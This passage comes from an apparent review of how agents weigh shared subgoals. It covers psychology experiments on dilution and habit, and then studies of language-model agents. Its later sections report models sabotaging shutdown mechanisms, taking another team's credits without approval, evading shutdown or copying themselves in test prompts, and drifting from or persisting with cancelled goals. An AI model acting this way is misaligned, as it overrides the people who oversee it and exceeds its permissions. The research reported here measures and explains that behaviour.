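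The experimenter would then need to measure how much weight the agent gives S. Internal numbers are hard to compare between agents, and a skill in Andreas and colleagues' system has no single value. A better method is to offer the agent a side reward that makes S impossible, such as a payment for lending out the kettle, and to vary the payment until the agent accepts it half the time. The agent would first have to learn what payments are worth from offers that don't involve S. If it turns down a payment worth 30 to protect a subgoal worth 24, it is giving the subgoal excess weight.

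Practice could distort the result. A subgoal with four parent goals normally comes up more often in training, so the agent may become better at achieving it and have good reason to refuse a larger reward. The experimenter should therefore give the agent the same amount of practice on the subgoal S in every graph.

The experimenter could also use the same agents to test for detached weight. After training, the experimenter would cancel the parent goals one at a time and repeat the offers, first with learning switched off and then with it on. An agent that recalculates its values should accept any offer once the last parent goal is gone, while one that relies on stored values may keep refusing. To find out whether sharing makes this worse, the experimenter would compare S with a subgoal that has only one parent goal but the same total value and the same amount of practice.

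## Experiments with people and animals

Psychologists have run rough versions of both tests. In one, they have asked people to judge a means that serves either one goal or several. In the other, they have made a reward worthless to see whether rats and people keep working for it.

### Dilution

In goal-systems theory, a psychological account of motivation, a person's goals and means form a network of associations in memory. A means is "unifinal" if it serves one goal and "multifinal" if it serves several, so a multifinal means corresponds to a shared subgoal.

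In 2007 Ying Zhang, Ayelet Fishbach and Arie Kruglanski reported that people judge a means less effective for one goal when it also serves another, which they called the dilution effect. In *Counterfinality* (2018), Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues give the example of a mouthwash that prevents cavities and whitens teeth. People would expect it to whiten less well than one that only whitens.

In one of the 2007 experiments, Zhang and colleagues strengthened the association between a means and an additional goal. Participants then rated the means as less useful for the original goal. In another, participants listed things they could accomplish in the library, and one group also listed two goals they could not accomplish there. That group rated going to the library as more useful than the other participants did.

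The proposed explanation comes from research on memory, where an item with more connections has a weaker link to each. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the strengths of the links between a means and its goals add up to a constant. If hot water has a total strength of 12, its link to the tea gets all 12 when only the tea needs it, and 6 when the pasta needs it equally. In a path sum, by contrast, adding the pasta increases the total and leaves the tea's contribution unchanged.

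Dilution therefore works against the overvaluing of shared subgoals. But dilution is still an error in cases like the kitchen example, because hot water works just as well for tea when it is also needed for pasta.

With products, dilution may be a sensible inference. *Jack of All Trades or Master of One* (2006) discusses the belief that competing products offer about the same value for money. Someone who believes this will expect a product that does more things to do each of them less well. This belief explains the mouthwash result more easily than the library result, because the participants presumably already knew the library.

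If the links share a constant total, a means that harms another goal should seem more effective for the goal it serves. Schumpe and colleagues tested this prediction by asking 96 people with tattoos why they had got one, how much it had hurt, and how well it had achieved their aim. People who reported more pain also rated the tattoo as more effective, with a correlation of 0.42. But pain may not be the cause, because a large tattoo may hurt more and also be better for showing off.

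In a follow-up experiment, 49 students read the label of a mouthwash for preventing sore throats. One version said it would not burn, and the other warned that it burns but kills the germs. Students who read the warning thought the product was more harmful, and those who thought it was more harmful tended to judge it more effective. An agent with this bias could take damage to its other goals as a sign that a subgoal was working.

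Dilution also occurs when one goal has several means. *Diluting Identity* treats social groups as means to people's goals. In two studies, people identified less with a group when they could easily think of other groups that served the same goal. This may be reasonable, since a substitute lowers the marginal value of a means, as the boiling-water tap lowers the kettle's.

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the 2007 experiments, and *Counterfinality* shares an author with them. *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* (Highhouse, Freier and colleagues, 2022) reports a failed replication with 796 participants, but it concerns a different effect of the same name, in which irrelevant information changes people's predictions.

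### Preferring means that serve several goals

People rate a multifinal means lower for each goal, but they often look for one when they have several goals. *The multifinality constraints effect* (Köpetz, Faber and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments on this. Fewer means qualify when a means has to advance every active goal. In *The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit*, Köpetz (2007) found that reminding people of their other goals narrowed their lunch options to ones that saved time.

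*The quest for multifinality in goal pursuit* also reports that this narrowing of means was strongest when finding a suitable one that served both goals seemed moderately feasible. When people were highly committed to one goal, they suppressed the competing goal and again considered the full range of means to the first.

People may also choose shared means without meaning to. In *Multifinality in Implicit Choice*, Chun, Sleeth-Keppler and colleagues (2011) examined whether choices made for a stated goal also serve background goals. At least one of their five experiments used a prime, a cue intended to activate a goal without the participant noticing. Such methods call for caution, because Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, twice failed to reproduce a well-known 2001 result from a different priming experiment.

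Dilution and the preference for multifinal means can both be real, because dilution concerns the chance of achieving each goal and the preference concerns the total benefit. Suppose a shopper values white teeth and healthy teeth at 10 each. The probabilities below are invented and represent the shopper's own estimates.

| | Chance of whitening | Chance of preventing cavities | Worth if only whitening matters | Worth if both matter |
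|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitening mouthwash | 0.8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Dual-purpose mouthwash | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 | 12 |

A shopper who wants only whiter teeth should buy the whitening mouthwash, and one who wants both benefits should buy the dual-purpose one. The dual-purpose mouthwash is better for the second shopper only because dilution is partial. If the 0.8 were split equally between the two goals, each chance would be 0.4 and the total would still be 8. So if people prefer multifinal means for their total benefit, the constant-sum rule can't hold exactly for the chances on which they base their choices.

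*Beyond Goal Commitment* supports this division between chance of success and benefit. People who were more confident of reaching their goal rated multifinal means as more useful and means that harm other goals as less useful. A confident person has less need for the means that seems most likely to work, so they can look for one with extra benefits.

People can also give a means too little weight because it is a means. UCLA Anderson Review's *Free Shipping* describes six experiments by Franklin Shaddy and Ayelet Fishbach, in which people invested less time and money in something they saw as a prerequisite for another goal. For example, people may put less effort into a diet when it is only a step towards running a faster five kilometres, which undervalues the diet if the faster run depends on it.

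### How people choose subgoals

In the studies above, people judged a means they were given. Carlos Correa, Mark Ho, Frederick Callaway, Thomas Griffiths and others have studied which subgoals people choose for themselves. They start from the idea that subgoals reduce the computation needed for planning. For example, a ten-step route with three choices at each step has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences. If the planner first picks a place halfway and plans each half separately, there are only 3⁵ + 3⁵ = 486 sequences to consider.

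*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2022) proposes that people choose subgoals that reduce the cost of planning without making the result much worse. In an experiment with 806 people and 30 maps, participants' choices fitted this account better than rival theories. They fitted betweenness centrality best of all, a simple rule that favours places on many of the shortest routes between other places. For example, if a single doorway connects two rooms of five squares each, the doorway is on the shortest route for all 25 pairs of squares in different rooms.

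People therefore favour subgoals that many possible trips share. This finding shows which places they use to organize their plans, but not that they would give up more to get through a doorway than doing so is worth.

*Structurally guided task decomposition in spatial navigation tasks* (2023) extended this account to more complex navigation problems. Its model captured the strategies of most participants, but after 12 trials 32.5 percent still did not choose the subtask that required less planning. Participants also changed their strategies as they gained experience, which a model of fixed preferences leaves out.

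An agent that works on one subgoal at a time can miss an action that would advance two. In *Compositional subgoal representations*, Correa, Callaway and colleagues propose that people avoid this by keeping several subgoals in mind at once. Their model explained people's behaviour better than either a model that pursues subgoals one by one or a model that looks only a few steps ahead without subgoals. People could pursue only a limited number of subgoals at once, and the limit differed from person to person. The robots in the coarticulation experiments also combine subgoals, but they can check fifty in order of priority at every step.

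Choosing means gets harder as more of them serve several goals. *The Computational Challenges of Pursuing Multiple Goals* represents goals and means as a graph and identifies two problems. One is to achieve every goal with as few means as possible, and the other is to achieve as many goals as possible with a limited number of means. Both are believed to be intractable in general, as is finding the best solution to a goal graph, but good approximations are easy to compute when the graph resembles a tree. The initial prediction was that people would also do better when the goal graph was more tree-like.

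### When the reward loses its value

None of these studies tests whether a means keeps its weight after its goal is gone. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that it can, and called this the functional autonomy of motives. One of his examples was a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living, later became a wealthy banker, and still longed for the sea. But the sailor may have loved the sea from the start, which is the same weakness Goertzel noted in his own example.

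Experiments can control for this by creating the means themselves. In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the outcome-devaluation test for rats. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the procedure:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters make the pellets undesirable. They either let the rat eat its fill or give it a drug that causes nausea after it eats them.
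3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing has become pointless.

After moderate training, rats press less for a devalued food than for one they still want, but after extensive training they keep pressing for the devalued food. Psychologists call this a habit, meaning that the surroundings trigger the action regardless of what the result is worth. In a goal graph, the weight on pressing has become detached from the value of the food.

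A common explanation is that the brain has two systems. One chooses actions by their expected results, and the other strengthens links between situations and actions through repetition. Damage to different parts of a rat's brain can impair one system but not the other, which supports this view.

### Attempts to overtrain people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same pattern in 31 people who pressed keys for snacks. The participants ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days were then more likely to keep pressing for that snack than those who had trained for one day.

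De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits in people by overtraining, and failed each time. In their first experiment, 74 students responded to signals by pressing foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to the left or right wrist. One group practised with each signal twice and another 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist's electrodes and told the students that no more shocks would come there. Responses to that wrist's signal fell by 74 percent on average, compared with 2 percent for the other wrist. The longer training did not significantly reduce this difference.

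The second experiment tested 72 people with unpleasant noises, and they practised each signal 4, 48 or 96 times. Responses to the harmless signal fell by 79 percent on average, and the group with the most practice was no less flexible than the group with the least. The two experiments don't rule out a small effect of training. A Bayesian comparison gave slight evidence against an effect in the first experiment and slight evidence for one in the second.

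In the third experiment, 43 people learned to press keys for different coins, practising some signals 160 times and others 32 times. A pretend stock market crash then made some coins costly to collect. They had to respond quickly, which should favour habits, but extra practice again made no difference. The last two experiments repeated Tricomi's task and did not reproduce the original result.

Two later teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also found that longer training had no effect on Tricomi's task. But most of their participants kept pressing for the devalued snack, whether they had trained for one day or three. Both teams concluded that the task might create habits within a day, so that further training adds little.

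Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a simpler explanation. Participants did not have to eat the snacks they earned during the test, so they might have pressed the key to save food for later, to do well in the experiment, or just to pass the time. In that case, pressing the key still served a goal, even though the experimenters had removed the one they knew about.

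To reduce these other motives, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and devalued one of the rewards by turning it into a loss. Of 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The amount of training again had no effect, but this time most participants adjusted their behaviour. The devaluation tended to have worked less well for those who persisted, and people who had misunderstood the instructions were more likely to persist. The data from Pool's and Gera's teams showed the same link between persistence and weak devaluation.

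Another standard test reverses the connection between action and reward, so that responding now prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test doesn't reveal habits in people either.

*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* provides some evidence on the other side. People trained on a game-like phone app instead of in a laboratory, and longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. However, the people who used the app most were more likely to stop when the reward lost its value, even though they had practiced more and earned more rewards. Repetition alone therefore doesn't explain who forms a habit.

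Other experiments detect habits by limiting the time people have to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe tasks in which the same people give the old response when they have to answer very quickly and the correct one when they have longer. The old response is still there, but people can usually override it if they have enough time.

### Applying the results to artificial agents

The rats changed gradually from flexible to fixed behaviour, but not all learning agents do. An agent that acts on stored values and can't learn during the devaluation test will fail it after any amount of successful training. One of Yudkowsky's causal goal systems will pass the test however much it has practised. To reproduce the rats' pattern, a designer would need an agent that shifts from planning to stored responses as it practises.

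The test also suits artificial agents, provided the experimenter confirms that each agent has registered the change. De Wit and colleagues point out that failing the test can reflect either strong habits or weak goal-directed control. Similarly, a language model that keeps pursuing a cancelled subgoal might have lost track of the cancellation.

The devaluation experiments don't vary how many goals an action serves, so they don't show whether sharing makes detachment more likely. Experimenters could test this by adapting the comparison proposed for learning agents, giving a rat one lever that delivers both food and water and another that delivers a single reward it wants just as much.

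Dilution is harder to transfer to artificial agents, since it seems to depend on how human memory links goals to means. A program that adds explicit numbers need not weaken one link when it gains another. But human judgements can influence an artificial agent that learns its reward from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues' proof of complete conflation assumes that people give each step its full value. If people undervalue prerequisites, as Shaddy and Fishbach found, the learned reward for a useful step could be smaller than the theorem implies. In the three-state example, however, even slight conflation traps the agent.

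## Tests of language-model agents with subgoals

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model act by calling tools, such as a search engine or a command line. Its subgoals are usually sentences that the model wrote. Experimenters can read them, but usually have no number showing how much each subgoal is worth.

### Subgoals as text

Before each step, the model receives a text called the context, which contains its instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The simplest agents keep a list of subtasks there. In *ReCAP* (2025), the program restates the parent task whenever a subtask finishes and prompts the model to revise the remaining subtasks. Each subtask has only one parent, so the tasks form a goal tree. If a kitchen robot boiled water for both tea and pasta, but the subtask was listed under making tea, the reminder would mention only the tea.

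Other agents represent tasks as graphs. *Plan-over-Graph* (2025) uses a directed acyclic graph whose links show which subtasks must come before others, and searches for the plan that takes the least time or money. In *Beyond Entangled Planning* (2026), a supervising model adds to such a graph during the work. The survey *Graphs Meet AI Agents* (2025) calls these structures task dependency graphs. Several later subtasks can depend on the same earlier one, so a subgoal can have several parents. But the links have no weights, so the agent can't calculate a path sum from them.

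An agent can also hand subtasks to other agents. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes instructions that delegated subtasks must advance the main task and not duplicate work. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a managing model can cancel a running subtask, for example because another agent's finding has made the subtask's goal obsolete. Subtasks waiting for the cancelled one then go ahead as if it had finished.

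That rule is risky for a shared subgoal. If the manager cancels "boil water" because nobody wants tea any more, the pasta step could start without hot water, having received only a cancellation notice. The manager can avoid this by also removing the subtask from the graph, because the program then requires the manager to rewire every waiting subtask that depended on it.

### Action probabilities in place of values

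The closest thing to a weight inside the model is the probability it gives to each possible next action. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) measured these probabilities in ALFWorld, a simulated household. In each of 116 situations, the agent stood at an object's destination, holding the object but not yet having cleaned, heated or cooled it as required. For example, it might have to put a heated mug on the side table and be standing there with a cold one. Six models faced each situation twice, once with the full goal and once with only the heating, cleaning or cooling. The results for one of them were:

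| Next action | Full goal | Heating, cleaning or cooling only |
|---|---|---|
| A step towards heating, cleaning or cooling | 14.6% | 77.6% |
| Putting the object down | 63.8% | 2.5% |
| Anything else | 21.6% | 19.9% |

All six models could identify the necessary step, but all shifted away from it toward an easier subgoal. Each subgoal served only the full goal, so sharing subgoals between goals did not cause the shift. A high probability for a subgoal also doesn't show how much a model would give up for it, since a model gives up very little by putting down a cold mug.

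### Running a common subtask once

Some systems rely on the model to avoid repeated work. *Sherlock* (2025) instructs its planning model to reuse earlier results. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) lets agents working in parallel see each other's claims. In one run, two of four agents began tuning the same parts of an optical device. One saw the other's claim, and they resolved the overlap before either had finished.

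Other systems merge duplicates automatically. Helium, the system in *Efficient LLM Serving for Agentic Workflows* (2026), merges parts of a workflow that have the same structure and inputs. It also stores the results of individual steps for reuse, but only if a step always gives the same output for the same input. Otherwise, a program that sends a model the same prompt three times to get three different drafts would get the same draft each time. Plan merging has the same problem when a plan calls for two spoonfuls of sugar, because merging the two identical steps would leave only one spoonful.

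*Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026) deals with shared procedures instead. Many requests to an office assistant require looking up an employee and then fetching a document, so the paper combines the two calls into one tool. This saves the model call between them, but the tool still runs separately for each request.

*HeraSys* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) merges steps across requests from different users. The program computes a signature for each step from its type, settings, input and the signatures of the steps before it. If a new step matches one that is waiting or running, the program runs the step once for both requests. If the matching step has already finished, the program reuses the result.

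This system also gives each step a number, which helps to determine what runs next. For a merged step $v^*$, the number is a sum:

$$\phi_{v^*} = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{M}(v^*)} \phi_v$$

Here $\mathcal{M}(v^*)$ is the set of steps that $v^*$ replaces, and $\phi_v$ measures how much further work step $v$ makes possible. A step that contributes 5 to each of three requests gets 15, so a shared subgoal in this working system gains weight with each request it serves.

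The sum is correct if the steps that follow are separate pieces of work. But if two requests also share the next step, that step runs only once, and adding contributions from before the merger counts it twice. The error should be short-lived, because the number affects only the order of waiting steps and is not used after the step has run.

Li and colleagues report that their system handled up to 1.85 times as many requests and cut the 99th-percentile completion time by a factor of up to 2.17. The system also changes how requests queue for the hardware, so these gains don't come from merging alone.

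### Graphs compared with trees and lists

In *DecomposeR*, Hussain, Wu and Lu (2026) trained a small model to write research plans as graphs. Search nodes collect evidence, synthesis nodes combine it, and an answer node produces the report. One search can feed several synthesis nodes. They also trained versions that wrote simpler plans, then compared the reports on three benchmarks.

| Form of plan | DeepResearchBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA-Mini |
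|---|---|---|---|
| List | 34.2 | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Tree | 38.6 | 39.8 | 65.3 |
| Graph | 41.8 | 42.0 | 71.4 |

Graphs did best on all three, but this doesn't show how much shared subgoals helped. The tree version limited each synthesis node to one input, which stopped it from combining evidence but still let one search feed several nodes. The list version had no synthesis nodes.

One term in the training reward directly rewards sharing. It is the fraction of searches that feed at least two later nodes, and it contributes up to 0.06 of a maximum reward of 1. In a plan with five searches, linking one more of them to a second node adds 0.012, even if that node has no use for the evidence, because the planner's reward doesn't depend on the final report. The model is rewarded for a means, as with conflation in learned rewards.

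During training, the number of links grew faster than the number of nodes. Hussain and colleagues attribute this to more reuse of evidence, although superfluous links would produce the same pattern. Removing the entire reward for graph structure lowered scores by 5 to 8 points. But that reward also depended on the number of searches and the variety of branches, so the benefit of the sharing term alone is unknown.

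### When the user changes the request

In *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, Chowdhury (2026) tested what agents do with finished work when a user changes their mind. Suppose an agent has searched for hotels, filtered them by location, and then filtered the results by rating. If the user now wants to be near the airport, both filtered lists are out of date. An agent that considers the rating filter by itself may keep the second list, because the user hasn't changed the required rating.

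Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule that looks at only one result can always make the best choice. The rating filter looks the same whether or not the location has changed, but the agent should keep its list in one case and discard it in the other.

Language models decided whether to keep, repair or discard each of 631 stored results in 188 artificial cases. The table shows the share of the possible savings that each model achieved, where 0 means no savings over starting again and 1 means the most possible. The number in brackets is how many out-of-date results the model reused.

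| What the model does | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each result alone | 0.28 (30) | 0.00 (0) | 0.04 (1) |
| Judges each result, knowing the status of its inputs | 0.52 (2) | 0.60 (17) | 0.15 (0) |
| Says once what changed | 1.00 (0) | 1.00 (0) | 1.00 (0) |

In the last row, the model only identifies the change, and an ordinary program works out which results the change affects. The program needs a record of which requirements each step depended on. In the other rows, the models missed much of the possible savings but reused few out-of-date results, so excessive persistence was not their main problem. Some results were used in several later steps, but the scores don't separate these from the rest.

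### Goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied whether agents return to their original goal after pursuing a subgoal for a long time. The agent manages a fund in a simulated stock market, and its root goal is to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The researchers instruct the agent to maximize profit first as a step towards that goal, for example until the fund reaches $5 billion. The agent then has to check the fund's size, notice that the fund has passed the threshold, and go back to reducing emissions.

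The subgoal has one parent goal, which stays active throughout. The test therefore shows whether the agent drops a subgoal that has served its purpose, but not whether it keeps a subgoal after the parent goal is cancelled.

Arike and colleagues compared each run with a baseline in which the agent pursued low emissions from the start. They used two scores from 0 to 1:

- Drift through action is the fall in the share of available money that the agent invests in low-emission stocks. If the share is 80 percent in the baseline and 60 percent after the profit phase, the score is 0.2.
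- Drift through inaction is the extra share of the portfolio that is still in high-emission stocks at the end.

The tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each condition. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the agent then had 10 steps to return to its root goal. All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, and it drifted slightly through inaction only in the hardest conditions.

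The agents generally drifted more through inaction than through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right stocks after the switch but often failed to sell the old ones. In some conditions, the agent also read messages from investors who argued for profit, which increased the drift.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same market to test newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. This time the agent reduced emissions first, as a subgoal with one parent, and then had to return to maximizing profit. The newer models consistently recognized when to switch, and most then drifted little, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B as the exceptions.

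The results were worse when a newer model took over a run that GPT-4o mini had begun. GPT-4o mini completed a 32-step subgoal phase and 10 steps after the switch. The newer model then had 10 more steps to correct the portfolio. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift. The others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

Some of this may have been misunderstanding, since in a related takeover test GPT-5 mini corrected the portfolio consistently only when its instructions stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room where agents had to order a queue of patients, every newer model except Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash fully recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini.

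In another experiment, Menon and colleagues replaced the root goal. After the agent had spent 15 steps maximizing profit, they edited its instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched. The old goal had no parent, so this experiment tests whether agents keep pursuing a cancelled root goal.

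### Tests of instrumental goals

Researchers have also tested whether language models adopt subgoals such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. InstrumentalEval, which Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025, has 76 prompts in six categories, including evading shutdown, self-copying and deception. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as instrumental behaviour. These subgoals could serve many possible goals, but each scenario normally gives the model only one main goal for them to serve.

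In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) ran the test on successive versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The rate was 25.0 percent after the model learned to imitate example answers. It rose to 46.1 percent early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then fell to 11.8 percent by the end.

The prompts often suggest the behaviour they test for. One asks how the model would deal with climate sceptics at a conference, including "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". Another says that the boss may replace the agent and cares only about results. Alparslan and colleagues found that differences in framing, such as harmful wording, explained only 15 percent of the variation in scores, but such hints could still raise the rate of the behaviour across the whole test.

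The scoring is also weak. Two judge models agreed on 68.75 percent of the answers on average, and on only 55 percent near the peak, which is little better than the 50 percent expected by chance. Another weakness is that the model only describes what it would do. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) measures sensitivity to wording by adding a short ending to each prompt that either encourages or forbids instrumental behaviour, then taking the difference between the rates of that behaviour under the two endings.

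In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models real tools in simulated workplaces. In one task, an agent has to keep a cloud service running on a budget that is too small. It can scale the service down or request an extension, but it can also take credits from another team without the required approval. This shortcut serves only one goal, the assigned task. A program checks what the agent did, so the main score doesn't depend on another model's rating.

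Agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Changing the conditions had these effects:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, approved route open | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, approved route blocked | 17.6% |
| Permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 0.5% |

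Telling agents that the task was critical made no difference. Agents that overstepped had usually tried the approved route first. When that route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, shortcuts fell from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18 when the agent had an approved way to report the problem.

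Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also discuss experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. In these experiments too, staying switched on served only one goal, which was finishing the problems. A later analysis attributed much of the sabotage to unclear instructions about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority.

### Three explanations of persistence

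An agent may keep pursuing a subgoal because it imitates earlier text in its context, because training gave it a habit, or because it attaches value to the subgoal itself. These explanations predict different behaviour once every parent goal is gone:

| Change made by the experimenter | Imitation | Trained habit | Value attached to the subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the earlier actions from the context | Stops | Continues | Continues |
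| Block the usual way of achieving the subgoal | Repeats the usual steps | Repeats the usual steps | Finds another way |

The predictions are somewhat confounded because an agent might infer from earlier actions that the owner values the subgoal, and deleting the record would remove that inferred value too.

Imitation has the most support. Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one message that repeated a single token, so the context was just as long but contained no examples of seeking profit. Drift was much lower in almost every case. They then replaced the agent's earlier responses with a meaningless sentence, and agents that had seen more of these examples followed their instructions less well. They call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant.

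The takeover experiments support the same conclusion, because the same trained model drifted more after reading a weaker model's record. But it also inherited a portfolio full of the wrong stocks, which made its task harder. In a test by Chowdhury, GPT-5 passed 11 percent of revised tasks when it kept the full message history, and 52 percent when that history was replaced with a summary of what was done and what remained. It also passed 11 percent when it started again, so the summary may have helped more than the removal of old messages.

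*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that three models readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy but resisted pressure to act against those values. This suggests that the models had acquired preferences in training. Violations also tended to increase as arguments accumulated in the context, so training and context can both influence behavior. The instructions were constraints rather than subgoals with parent goals, and the experiment doesn't show whether the preferences were habits or values.

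There is little sign that the agents valued the subgoal itself. The best evidence is that they almost never took the workplace shortcuts when these were permitted but useless. Agents that valued extra credits or continued operation for their own sake should have taken them more often. But the agents still had their assigned task in those runs, so the results don't show what happens when a parent goal disappears.

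To distinguish between the three explanations, experimenters could adapt the test proposed for learning agents, which cancels a shared subgoal's parent goals one at a time. After the last cancellation, they would replace the old messages with a neutral summary, block the usual route to the subgoal, and offer another route that requires the agent to give something up. If the agent understood the cancellations and still took the other route, imitation or habit alone would not explain its behavior.
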